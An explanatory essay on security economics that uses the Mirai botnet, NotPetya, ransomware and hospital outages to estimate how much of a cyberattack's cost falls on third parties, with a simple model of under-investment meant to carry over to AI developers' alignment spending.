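# Negative externalities of software insecurity and their analogue in AI catastrophic risk

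## What is a negative externality, and how does insecure software create one?

A negative externality is a cost that an activity imposes, without compensation, on people outside the transaction. The textbook example is a household that burns coal for heat and leaves its neighbours with the smoke and ash. Insecure software and connected devices can also create negative externalities, because an attacker who takes over one person's machine can use it to attack someone else. Security economics, a field that took shape around 2001, studies how such costs arise and who could prevent them. The same questions now apply to companies that build advanced AI systems, because failures of these systems could also harm mostly outsiders.

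Suppose a manufacturer ships every internet-connected home camera of one model with the same password. The manufacturer saves some engineering time, and the buyer gets a cheap camera. An attacker who knows the password takes control of thousands of these cameras and uses them to send an online shop so much traffic that its site goes down. The cameras have harmed a third party, since the shop neither made nor bought them. The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices that one attacker controlled remotely, attacked websites this way in 2016.

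Neither the owner of an insecure device nor its seller has much reason to notice the harm it does to others. A hijacked device often keeps working normally, as the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport observed in *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), so its owner may never connect it with an attack in the news. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Security and the Internet of Things* (2017) that owners do not care because the devices were cheap, still work, and hurt nobody they know, and that sellers do not care because they have moved on to newer models and the original buyers looked only at price and features.

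Suppose that giving each camera a separate password would cost the maker $1 per unit and spare strangers $5 of expected damage. Society as a whole would gain $4, but the maker would lose $1, so the maker leaves the password as it is. This is the private optimum, the level of protection that is best for the party paying for it. The social optimum is the level at which one more dollar spent on protection reduces society's total expected loss by exactly one dollar. It falls short of perfect security because protection beyond that point costs more than the damage it prevents. The two levels coincide if the maker internalises the whole loss, meaning that the maker bears it and so takes it into account when making decisions.

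For the shop, the missing password is a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, gives two tests for a public good in *Economics*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020): one person's use leaves no less for others, and there is no practical way to exclude anyone. Clean air and national defence meet both. A secured camera meets them only in part, because the password also keeps strangers from watching the owner's living room. An owner might pay for that privacy, but nobody can charge the shop for the benefit it receives.

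### Poor security without an externality

Cameras would often be insecure even if no attacker used them against a stranger. McFadden, Wood and colleagues (2019) distinguished two other causes of insecurity from the external cost in *The economics of the security of consumer-grade IoT products and services*, a study for the Internet Society.

Buyers cannot judge how secure software is. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) applies to software an effect that the economist George Akerlof explained with used cars. If 50 good cars worth $2,000 each are on sale beside 50 "lemons" worth $1,000 each, and buyers cannot tell them apart, they will offer about the average, $1,500. Owners of good cars then withdraw them, and the price falls towards $1,000. Similarly, a maker of secure cameras struggles to charge more for security that buyers cannot see. When the British consumer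 group Which? examined 253 connected products between 2019 and 2021, it found clear information on how long security updates would last for only four of them. Some buyers also assume that products are already secure. In a survey cited by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 72% of those who left security out of their top four considerations did so because they expected it to be built in.

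The other cause is that the buyer bears a loss the maker could have prevented. If a burglar opens a connected door lock, the householder suffers and the manufacturer typically does not. This is a failure of incentives, but the householder is a party to the sale. A buyer who knew the lock was weak and bought it because it was cheap accepted the risk in return for the lower price, and nobody outside the sale bears the loss.

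Definitions differ on whether costs to software buyers count as an externality. In *Information Security and Externalities* (2007), Schneier counted everything buyers spend to protect themselves, because the vendor makes the decision and others pay for it. The narrower definition, which excludes buyers, is more useful for working out remedies. A trustworthy label or a warranty would help a buyer who cannot judge quality, but neither would help an online shop harmed by someone else's insecure camera, because the shop did not buy the camera. Even a perfectly informed camera owner would have little reason to pay extra to protect the shop.

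### The comparison with pollution

Hal Varian, an economist then at Berkeley, made that last point in a newspaper column in 2000, after a series of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until legitimate users cannot reach it. Anderson retold it in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), writing that a computer user might happily spend $100 on protection against attack but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop the same machine being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. The sums are illustrative rather than measured, and later versions changed the $100 to $20. Varian wanted the cost to fall on the operators of the networks that the attack traffic came from, who could then press their customers to install defences or supply the software themselves.

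Anderson's paper often gets the credit for founding the field, but his own account in *Security Economics* (2012) is more modest. About 17 people heard the talk in December 2001, and the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, in June 2002, turned scattered observations into a discipline. Anderson and Moore's *Information Security Economics* (2007) traced the pollution comparison to earlier work, published in 2000 by Jean Camp and Catherine Wolfram. Camp and Wolfram treated vulnerabilities as a negative externality like air pollution and proposed trading credits for them, as governments do with carbon.

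In 2006, Anderson and Moore wrote in *Science* that network insecurity is "somewhat like air pollution or traffic congestion" because people who connect insecure machines to the internet do not bear the full consequences. The camera's owner is more like a factory owner, who may live upwind of the pollution, than a driver on a crowded road, who suffers a small part of the congestion they add to.

Smoke does damage on its own, but a weak password harms nobody until a criminal uses it, so society can pursue the criminal instead of fixing the password. Anderson asked in *Economics* whether air pollution or air defence is the right analogy. By 2020 a single provider seemed to dominate the market in denial-of-service attacks for hire, and with so few opponents, arrests may do more than millions of better passwords. The earlier case of the Rustock botnet also supports pursuing criminals. It sent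 about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its operators roughly $3.5 million, while fighting spam cost about $1 billion worldwide. Anderson and colleagues estimated that each dollar of criminal income had cost everyone else a hundred. This is a good argument about where to spend public money, but it doesn't change the software maker's incentive, because the maker pays the same whether the attackers are few or many.

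### A basic model

A short calculation shows how large the gap between the private and the social optimum can become. A maker spends an amount s on security. With no spending the chance of a harmful event is p₀, and spending reduces it to p₀·exp(−ks), where k measures how effective each dollar is. If the event happens, the total loss to everyone is L. The maker bears a fraction φ (phi) of it, the internalised share, between 0 and 1. The maker therefore chooses s to minimise its own expected cost:

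s + φ·L·p₀·exp(−ks)

The first term rises by one dollar with every dollar spent. The second falls, quickly at first and then more slowly. The sum is lowest where the two effects balance, which is where the derivative equals zero:

1 − φ·k·L·p₀·exp(−ks) = 0

Solving for s gives

s = ln(φ·k·p₀·L) / k

whenever φ·k·p₀·L is greater than 1. If it is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves the maker no more than a dollar, and the best choice is to spend nothing. Putting the solution back into p₀·exp(−ks) gives the risk that remains, 1/(φ·k·L). The social optimum is the same calculation with φ = 1, which leaves a risk of 1/(k·L). So a maker who spends anything at all leaves a risk 1/φ times the socially optimal one.

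Suppose the loss is $100 million, the initial risk is 20%, and k is 1 per $1 million, so that each million spent removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The first million cuts the risk from 20% to 7.4% and saves $12.6 million in expected losses. The second saves $4.6 million and the third $1.7 million. A fourth would save only $0.6 million, less than it costs, so society would want the maker to stop at about $3 million. A maker who bears a tenth of the loss gets only a tenth of those savings, or $1.26 million from the first million and $0.46 million from the second. It stops at about $0.7 million, because each further dollar would save it less than a dollar.

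| Share the maker bears (φ) | Spending on security | Remaining risk | Maker's expected loss | Others' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.0 million | 1% | $1 million | $0 |
| 0.1 | $0.7 million | 10% | $1 million | $9 million |
| 0.05 | $0 | 20% | $1 million | $19 million |

The maker's own expected loss, in the fourth column, stays at $1 million because the maker lets the risk grow as its share of the loss shrinks. Everyone else bears the rest. At φ = 0.1, the maker underspends by $2.3 million, which leaves everyone else with an expected loss of $9 million. Below φ = 0.05, spending stays at zero and the risk stays at 20%, so the 1/φ rule no longer applies.

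Chattopadhyay, Feamster and colleagues, in *Selling a Single Item with Negative Externalities* (2019), used the same curve to study home devices that, when compromised, harm people who neither bought nor sold them. The buyer chooses how much effort to put into securing the device, and a fine for letting it be compromised replaces φ·L. The solution has the same form, so where the buyer makes any effort, the remaining risk is 1/(k × fine). With no fine, the buyer makes no effort. They called the exponential curve "clearly stylized" but defended it because enough effort can push the risk as low as one likes, and because the first steps, such as setting a password, reduce it the most.

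Both are assumptions, and the model also assumes that only one party can act. In practice, owners, network operators and victims can all protect themselves, and models with several parties give different results. The maker is assumed to know p₀, k and L, and to care only about the average outcome, so that a 1% chance of losing $100 million weighs the same as a certain loss of $1 million. Spending is assumed to change how likely the harm is but not how bad it is, and attackers are assumed not to respond by looking for another way in. Finally, the model fixes the share φ in advance, whereas a court might make a careless maker pay more than a careful one.

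The model also equates money spent with protection gained, but the history of cash machines suggests the two can differ. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could generally insist that their systems were secure and leave the customer with the loss. The model would therefore predict that British banks spent less on security. According to Anderson, they spent more and suffered more fraud, because American banks spent their money more effectively. In this case, a low φ made the banks less careful. It is therefore safer to interpret s as effective protection, which spending figures can overstate.

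### From cameras to AI

The same algebra can also be applied to AI. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is very capable or unobserved. An AI catastrophe is mass death, up to human extinction, or very large economic damage that an AI system causes or enables. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, decide how much to spend on alignment, as the camera's maker decides about passwords. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm are third parties, like the online shop. How large is φ for a frontier developer, and if it is small, how far does private spending on alignment fall below what society would choose?

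## What did the Mirai botnet and its successors cost people who never bought the devices?

The Mirai botnet of 2016 can be used to estimate the harm that insecure cameras do to strangers. Mirai was malware that infected cameras, video recorders and home routers and let an attacker control them. Manufacturers had shipped these devices with default passwords, often the same for every unit of a model and sometimes as simple as "123456", and many owners never changed them. Each infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins, and tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62 on each one it found. When a pair worked, the infected device reported the address to the attacker's server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then began its own search while it waited for a central server to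 send it a target to attack.

### How many devices, and whose?

Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, counted infections with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that they monitored for unsolicited traffic. The messages Mirai sent to search for new devices were easy to recognise because a field that normally holds a random number always held the destination address. The telescope recorded 116.2 billion such messages over seven months, when chance would have produced about 86. They came from 55.4 million addresses, but that figure greatly overstates the number of devices because internet providers keep changing the addresses of home connections. The researchers therefore counted how many devices were searching at the start of each hour.

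In the first minute of Mirai's spread on August 1, 2016, 834 devices began scanning for others to infect. Mirai had infected about 64,500 devices within 20 hours. The number of infected devices settled at 200,000 to 300,000 in September, rose briefly to 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

Antonakakis and colleagues tried to identify the devices' makers by comparing the infected addresses with a public scan of the internet that records how devices identify themselves. They could name a type, model or maker for only 31.5% of the responses, so their ranking favours products that are easy to recognise. Most of the identifiable devices were security cameras, video recorders and consumer routers, and the leading makers were Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik. Dahua accounted for 36.4% of the responses over HTTPS, the web's encrypted protocol.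 Several of these makers are large, established companies, so the infected devices did not come only from obscure brands.

The infected devices and their targets were mostly in different countries. On the day of the first famous attack, Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the infections, while about half of the targets over the following months were in the United States. An American regulator could have banned the sale of every insecure camera in the country and still left most of the botnet in place.

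### Three attacks

On September 21, 2016, Mirai hit KrebsOnSecurity, journalist Brian Krebs's site about cybercrime, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. That was 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on the site since 2012. The internet company Akamai had been protecting the site for free, but stopped because the traffic was starting to hurt its paying customers. The site was offline for nearly four days, until Google took over its protection. One of Mirai's convicted authors later told Krebs that the attacker had rented 24,000 devices for a few hundred dollars (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018).

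Dyn, the target on October 21, ran part of the system that translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. While the attack overwhelmed Dyn's servers, many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter, although nobody had attacked those sites. The attack was initially said to come from tens of millions of addresses. According to the security company Bitdefender, Dyn later put the number of infected devices at about 100,000, and the attack affected millions of users in the United States. The attacker may have had no interest in most of those users. Antonakakis and colleagues found that all the Dyn addresses under attack served Sony's PlayStation network, and that the same botnet was attacking other gaming services that day. Dyn reportedly lost about 8% of its customers afterwards, a figure that McFadden and colleagues cite.

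In late November a new variant attacked home routers through the channel that internet providers use to manage them remotely. It caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom that, according to Krebs's headline, knocked 900,000 Germans offline. These people were using the attacked routers, so unlike Krebs they were not third parties. Deutsche Telekom patched the routers quickly through an automatic update system, and by December 10 the European networks that had briefly been among the most infected had dropped back. The quick response fits the idea that companies act faster when the damage reaches their own customers, but it also depended on the update system. Many of the cameras in Mirai had no way to receive a fix.

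### What the attack cost the devices' owners

In *rIoT* (2018), Kim Fong, Kurt Hepler, Rohit Raghavan and Peter Rowland of the University of California, Berkeley, tried to estimate what the attack on Krebs cost the people whose devices took part. They bought several devices and tried to infect them with Mirai. Only two could still be infected, a Samsung camera and a Dreambox video recorder, and the camera needed some hacking first. They then measured electricity and data use with and without the infection. The infected recorder used less than 1% more electricity and the camera at least 13% more, according to The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018). In half an hour, the infected recorder used 3 megabytes of data and the camera just over 6.

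The researchers applied these measurements to 24,000 devices over the 77 hours of the attack. Osborne's *Mirai DDoS attack against KrebsOnSecurity cost device owners $300,000* reports their estimates as $4,207.03 an hour for data and $0.42 an hour for electricity. Over 77 hours that comes to about $324,000, or $13.50 per device. The 42 cents must cover all 24,000 devices together for the total to match, so the electricity for the whole attack cost about $32.

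Nearly the entire estimate therefore depends on the price of data, which most owners would never have paid. A home connection without a data cap costs the same whether or not the camera is attacking someone, so Krebs suspected that $13.50 was too high. The researchers told him that providers still have to supply the bandwidth and will probably recover the cost through higher fees. If so, all the provider's customers share the cost, and the owner pays only a small part of it.

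The estimate is also incomplete, because it covers only electricity and data during one attack. It excludes the weeks a device may have spent searching for others to infect, any time or money the owner spent cleaning or replacing it, and the costs to Krebs, Akamai and the people whose connections slowed down. The number of devices is uncertain too. The 24,000 figure came from one of the criminals, while Google logged 158,839 addresses in a one-minute attack on the same site four days later.

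### Who paid?

The ledger below combines the attacks on Krebs and Dyn. The attacker's rent is included for comparison.

| Party | What the attack cost them | Size, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Rent for the devices | A few hundred dollars (Krebs) |
| Manufacturers | None of the targets' losses | – |
| Device owners | Electricity and data | About $13.50 each, probably less without a data limit (Krebs) |
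| Internet providers | Carrying the attack traffic | Not measured separately |
| Targets and their protectors | Lost service, lost customers, defence | Nearly four days offline (Krebs); about 8% of customers (Dyn) |
| The targets' users | Services they could not reach | Millions of people (Dyn); no estimate in money |

Two rows may include some of the same money, because the Berkeley researchers counted data use as a cost to owners, though providers may have paid for it. The largest sum is Akamai's estimate that continuing to protect Krebs's site would have cost it millions of dollars. Akamai avoided that cost by dropping the site.

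Other estimates of what targets lose come mostly from companies that sell protection. Kaspersky put the average cost of a successful denial-of-service attack at $120,000 for small and medium-sized businesses, and at up to $2 million for large ones. In a survey by NETSCOUT Arbor, 56% of organisations reported losses of between $10,000 and $100,000 from such attacks in 2017. These companies have an interest in reporting large losses, but even a tenth of Kaspersky's $120,000 would be hundreds of times what one device owner lost.

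These figures allow a rough estimate of a device owner's φ, the share of the total loss that the decision maker bears. Suppose that the attack on Krebs did $3 million of damage to others, an illustrative figure in line with Akamai's "millions". That is $125 for each of the 24,000 devices. An owner who really lost $13.50 bore about a tenth of the total, and an owner with no data limit bore almost nothing. The manufacturer bore almost none of the loss in either case, unless buyers punished the brand. But the $125 is an average, and securing a single camera would have prevented much less damage, because the attacker could have rented another.

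### Why the owner of a working camera does nothing

Even owners who wanted to help would have struggled. Mirai existed only in temporary memory, so restarting a device removed it, but the infection usually came straight back. According to Krebs, a typical cheap camera with its factory password lasted about three minutes online before Mirai took it over. *Business Model of a Botnet*, a 2018 analysis of what botnets cost to run, put the price of reinfecting a device at about nine cents. To prevent reinfection, owners also had to change the password, but some manufacturers had built it permanently into the device.

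Sombatruang, Caulfield and colleagues (2022), in *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT*, surveyed 328 people in Japan who owned connected devices, and only 31% said they had changed a default password during setup. Of those who thought their devices were probably safe, 53% said one reason was that they had seen nothing suspicious in their financial accounts, but a camera attacking a stranger's website would leave no trace there. Nine of the 20 people interviewed in the same project relied on reports from antivirus software. One of them ran it on a computer and took its reports as evidence that everything else on the home network was safe too.

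An internet provider is better placed to notice, since the traffic crosses its network, but its incentive to act is also weak. The same researchers surveyed 27 Japanese providers, which typically rated the security of customers' devices as a medium priority, though small providers rated it low. One large provider said it was easy to show executives that reducing spam saved money, but difficult to make the same case for securing connected devices. Providers that warned customers about a vulnerable device found that many ignored the message, partly because the harm was hypothetical.

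However, owners said they would pay for monitoring and filtering, and providers ranked social responsibility second among their concerns, ahead of their reputation and their costs. Owners can say in a survey that they would pay without having to do so, and the low rate of password changes is better evidence of how they act. Providers' actions are more encouraging. The number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5% between September 2016 and February 2017, and Antonakakis and colleagues suspected that the company had stepped in.

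### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the botnets of 2026

Mirai's author published its source code on September 30, 2016, and KrebsOnSecurity (2016) predicted that many new botnets would follow. By February 2017 Antonakakis and colleagues could distinguish 33 groups of control servers. One descendant, Satori, peaked at almost 700,000 devices, according to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025).

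The largest device botnets of 2025 and 2026 were Aisuru and its variant Kimwolf. According to Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet*, Aisuru hijacked routers, cameras, video recorders and firewalls. Kimwolf had infected more than two million Android televisions and streaming devices by early 2026, the trade magazine Pipeline reported. Such counts are still rough; Akamai estimated that the two botnets together controlled between one million and four million devices.

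Their record attack, in late 2025, reached 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the peak of the attack on Krebs. It lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from such traffic, detected and blocked it automatically, according to The Hacker News (2026). Peak traffic is therefore a poor measure of damage, since a much smaller attack can do more harm to an unprotected target. Cloudflare (2026) reported in its *DDoS Threat Report* for the third quarter of 2026 that 98% of attacks stayed below one gigabit per second, a rate it called more than enough to overwhelm a server or website. The cost to third parties now includes what sites pay for a large company's protection, whether or not anyone attacks them.

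The networks between the infected devices and their targets also have to carry the traffic. Arelion, which runs long-distance internet lines, found that Aisuru's attacks often exceeded one terabit per second across its network, according to Pipeline. That is more than one and a half times the peak of the attack on Krebs, although traffic volume doesn't measure how much Arelion or its other customers lost. The attackers also demanded money from some victims to stop. Court documents cited by Akamai allege that Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands and Kimwolf more than 25,000. By comparison, Akamai recorded about 64,000 commands from Mirai's control servers over five months, which came to 15,194 separate attacks after the researchers removed duplicates.

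On March 19, 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had worked with Canadian and German authorities to dismantle the servers behind the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. KrebsOnSecurity reported that together the four had compromised more than three million devices. A suspect now faces charges in Canada and the United States.

The effect of the police operation is hard to judge. Cloudflare counted 251 attacks above one terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second, and linked the drop to the operation. But the operation came before the second quarter began, so either its effect was delayed or it was only part of the reason. StormWall, which also sells DDoS protection, saw no improvement in Russia by June, according to CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026). New botnets called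 Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot had also appeared by the third quarter. In that quarter, ten years after the first Mirai infections, Cloudflare classified 46.5% of the attack traffic it blocked at the network level as Mirai.

Attackers can use hijacked devices to hide where their attacks come from, as well as to flood websites. *US Disrupts Global Botnet Used by China-Linked QTFY Hackers* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in August 2026 US authorities disrupted a botnet that QTFY, a hacking group linked to China, had used to conceal attacks on government agencies and critical infrastructure. The devices' owners would have been even less likely to notice this than a flood of traffic.

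Seizing an attacker's servers leaves the devices vulnerable to the next attacker. Antonakakis and colleagues expected attackers to move on from factory passwords to software flaws, and some of Mirai's descendants did exploit such flaws. The password laws that several countries have since passed therefore close only one way in. They also do little about devices already in people's homes. Japan requires new devices to be secure by default, but the providers that Sombatruang and colleagues consulted said the many devices sold before the rule took effect were still a problem.

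## How far do ransomware and worm losses spread beyond the organisation attacked?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that attackers can demand payment. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer and can destroy data as it spreads. Unlike the owner of a hijacked camera, victims of either have an obvious reason to care about security, because a company that cannot open its own files starts losing money at once. For an attacked organisation, φ is therefore well above zero, but it is below one because customers, suppliers and neighbours also lose money, and because a ransom can fund an attack on someone else.

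### NotPetya and its victims' customers

On June 27, 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a worm aimed at Ukraine. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the data because the attackers had kept no record of the codes that would unlock it. They had planted the worm in M.E.Doc, a tax-reporting program that many companies in Ukraine used. It infected multinationals through their Ukrainian subsidiaries and then spread through their networks around the world.

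NotPetya spread between computers using EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows machines that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked that April. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many companies had not installed it, reportedly because they feared updates would disrupt their other software. NotPetya needed only one unprotected computer to get started, since it could collect passwords there and use them to enter computers that had the fix.

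The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and its terminals in the port of New York and New Jersey went back to paper. The drug maker Merck could not supply some vaccines.

In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) measured what such failures cost the victims' customers. They used company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles to identify eight listed companies that NotPetya had hit directly and whose trading partners they could trace. The eight companies reported combined losses of $1.8 billion. They had 233 customers and 320 suppliers in a database of trading relationships.

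The researchers compared each customer with companies of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from any of the eight. Their example is two American medical equipment makers, one that ships with Maersk and one that ships with Evergreen, a rival the worm missed. If the first company's profits fall relative to the second's after June 2017, the trouble at Maersk is the likely reason. Whether a shipping company has an office in Ukraine has little to do with how well its customers are run, and the two groups' profits had followed similar trends before the attack.

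As a share of assets, customers' annual profits fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, about a quarter of the median company's profit. The study estimates their total losses at $7.3 billion, four times what the eight direct victims lost. Customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Most customers could absorb the losses by using up cash and borrowing more, at higher interest rates, without cutting jobs or investment. The study found no clear losses among the eight companies' suppliers or the customers' own customers.

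The evidence that customers lost money is stronger than the evidence for how much they lost. The estimate of 1.3 points has a standard error of 0.6, so the 95% range runs from about 0.1 to 2.5 points. Scaling the $7.3 billion estimate in proportion gives a range of $0.7 billion to $14 billion.

The conversion into dollars is also doubtful. The paper's averages produce about $7.3 billion if customers' profits fell by 1.3%, but the measured drop was 1.3% of their *assets*, a far larger amount. For the same companies, that drop would be more than $100 billion a year. This total is hard to believe, and may arise because the statistical method gives small and large companies equal weight. The researchers called their figure conservative, but the fourfold ratio is best read as a rough indication.

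The loss to society was smaller than the sum of the individual losses, because some of them were gains for others. For example, a customer who moved a shipment from Maersk to Evergreen gave Evergreen new business. The direct victims also bore some of the cost of the disruption, because they lost customers. In 2018 their customers were more likely than similar companies to drop a supplier in the affected industry, and the difference came from the suppliers that NotPetya had hit. Losing business this way gives a company a reason to invest in security, and the $1.8 billion probably excludes most of that lost business.

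### The Jaguar Land Rover shutdown

When attackers broke into the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in 2025, suppliers suffered heavily. The company shut down its own computer systems at the start of September, and its British plants built no cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a nonprofit that estimates the cost of such incidents, put the loss to the UK at £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion), with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, including nearly 1,000 direct suppliers and thousands more further down the chain. Some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff. The Bank of England named the attack as one of two reasons why the economy grew by 0.2% that quarter instead of the 0.3% it had forecast, according to Hinton (2026), in *Half Of This Year's Manufacturing Ransomware Came From Groups That Did Not...*

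The suppliers of NotPetya's victims may have avoided losses because they could still deliver, or could sell to other customers. However, a company that makes parts for one carmaker's models often has no other buyer.

The £1.9 billion modelled estimate is probably too high. The Cyber Monitoring Centre assumed that each week without production cost JLR £108 million, and that output would recover in a straight line from October 8 until early January. On those assumptions, JLR lost about £1.2 billion in profit and fixed costs, before counting any production made up later. But according to JLR (2026), production was back to normal by mid-November. If the recovery ends then, JLR's loss falls to roughly £0.8 billion, and the suppliers' losses should shrink too, because the model used the same production schedule for them.

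Reports also differ on how much of the loss JLR bore. The Cyber Monitoring Centre expected the company to bear more than half, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. A New York Times investigation put JLR's own loss at about $350 million of the $2.5 billion, or 14%, as summarised in InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026). The smaller figure may leave out lost production, since five idle weeks at £108 million a week come to £540 million, or about $710 million. JLR's annual profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million, but this does not show which estimate is right, because the company also blamed US tariffs, the Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models.

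The British state took on part of the risk of lending to Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) after the cyberattack on the company. According to the UK Government's *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee*, a commercial bank would lend JLR up to £1.5 billion to support its supply chain, which employs about 120,000 people. The state's export credit agency would guarantee the loan, and such guarantees typically cover up to 80% of the bank's risk. Mahajan (2025) reported in *UK Government Backs £1.5bn Loan Guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover* that the business secretary had to instruct the agency to act because the loan fell outside its normal criteria. JLR had still not drawn the loan on March 31, 2026 (JLR, 2026), so taxpayers had covered no loss by then. Even so, a large manufacturer that expects similar help after an attack has less reason to prevent one.

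JLR had its own reason to help its suppliers, since it could not build cars without parts. Martin reports in *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion, says monitoring group* that it offered some of them cash up front. In this respect a supplier is better placed than the online shop attacked through a stranger's camera, because the company whose systems failed needs the supplier to survive.

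### Hospitals and other shared services

An attack on an organisation can also harm people who have never dealt with it. In May 2021, ransomware hit four San Diego County hospitals that handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. The hospitals lost their electronic records and imaging systems, sent ambulances elsewhere, and took four weeks to recover. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly 20,000 visits to two nearby emergency departments whose own computers worked normally.

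| At the two neighbouring departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Stroke patients did not wait significantly longer for a brain scan, and the study did not measure deaths or lasting harm. It also had no comparison group from another region, so a seasonal rise in illness could explain some of the increase. Daily visits were still almost 10% higher after the attack than before it, which could reflect seasonal illness or a slow return to normal. The jump in ambulance arrivals is easier to attribute to the attack, because the infected hospitals were turning ambulances away.

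The patients who gave up waiting had no contract with the infected hospitals and no way to judge their security. Those hospitals had no financial reason to consider the patients' lost care when setting their security budgets.

Shared computer systems spread disruption in a similar way. The WannaCry worm, which used the same leaked tool as NotPetya, infected 34 English hospital trusts in May 2017. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) found in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* that another 46 trusts reported disruption without being infected, either because they shared systems with infected organisations or because they had taken precautions. The study found no rise in deaths, but a researcher had stopped the worm within a day. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports that the attack still led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments and cost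 £92 million.

The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare disrupted much of the American health system. The company, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between insurers and hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. When it took its systems offline that February, many providers could no longer send bills or check patients' insurance. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. UnitedHealth put its own cost for the year at about $3.1 billion, so it bore a substantial part of the loss. It also lent providers billions of dollars, but they had to repay the loans and still bore the cost of the delays and extra work.

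### How one victim's ransom harms the next

UnitedHealth paid the attackers $22 million. Paying a ransom may help the victim recover sooner, but it also funds the criminals' tools and recruitment and shows others that ransomware is profitable. Refusing to pay is therefore partly a public good, because it benefits everyone the criminals might attack next, while the victim who refuses bears the resulting losses.

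*Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks on industrial systems, found that ransoms typically come to less than 5% of an attack's total cost, and often less than 1%. CDK Global, whose software runs car dealerships, paid a $25 million ransom in an attack that cost the industry about $1 billion. The Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro paid no ransom and lost between $67 million and $84 million.

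These ratios suggest that a ransom payment can easily benefit the victim while doing more harm than good overall. Suppose a company can pay $4 million or spend $10 million restoring its systems from backups. Paying saves it $6 million. If the ransom is 5% of the damage from a typical attack, each further attack costs its victim and others $80 million. The payment then does more harm than good if it causes more than 0.075 further attacks on average, or about one for every 13 payments. Nobody has measured how many further attacks a payment causes, and the company has no reason to consider them, since the next victim will probably be someone else.

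The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted about $814 million of ransom payments worldwide in 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023. Total payments fell again in the year to March 2026, although the average payment rose, according to Hinton (2026), in *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't*. Fewer victims must therefore have paid. The number of victims that criminals named on their websites fell by only 3%, to 7,366, so the drop in payments had not yet led many attackers to quit. In manufacturing, however, the number of victims rose to 1,183 in the first seven months of 2026, up 39.7% on the same months of 2025, according to a separate count that Hinton also reported.

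Criminals are also relying more on stolen data. The ten groups that leaked the most published 896 terabytes in the year to March 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. A company with good backups can restore its files without paying, but backups don't protect the customers, patients and employees whose records the criminals have copied.

Discouraging ransoms would not have prevented the most expensive attacks. NotPetya's creators were not after money. According to InternetUA's summary, the attackers at JLR never demanded any. The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reports that investigators now believe Russians were behind the JLR attack.

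### Who bore the loss from NotPetya?

NotPetya has the best figures on how losses were split between direct victims and their customers, because one study estimated both.

| Party | Loss | Share of the counted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the software (M.E.Doc's developer and Microsoft) | Not counted | – |
| Eight companies hit directly | $1.8 billion | 20% |
| Their 233 customers | $7.3 billion | 80% |

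The attacked companies' φ was therefore about 0.2. The share borne by the software makers, M.E.Doc's developer and Microsoft, was probably tiny. If they had lost a hypothetical $50 million between them, their share would have been about half a percent. M.E.Doc's developer was itself a victim of the hackers, and Microsoft had fixed its flaw before the attack, so neither was simply a careless seller.

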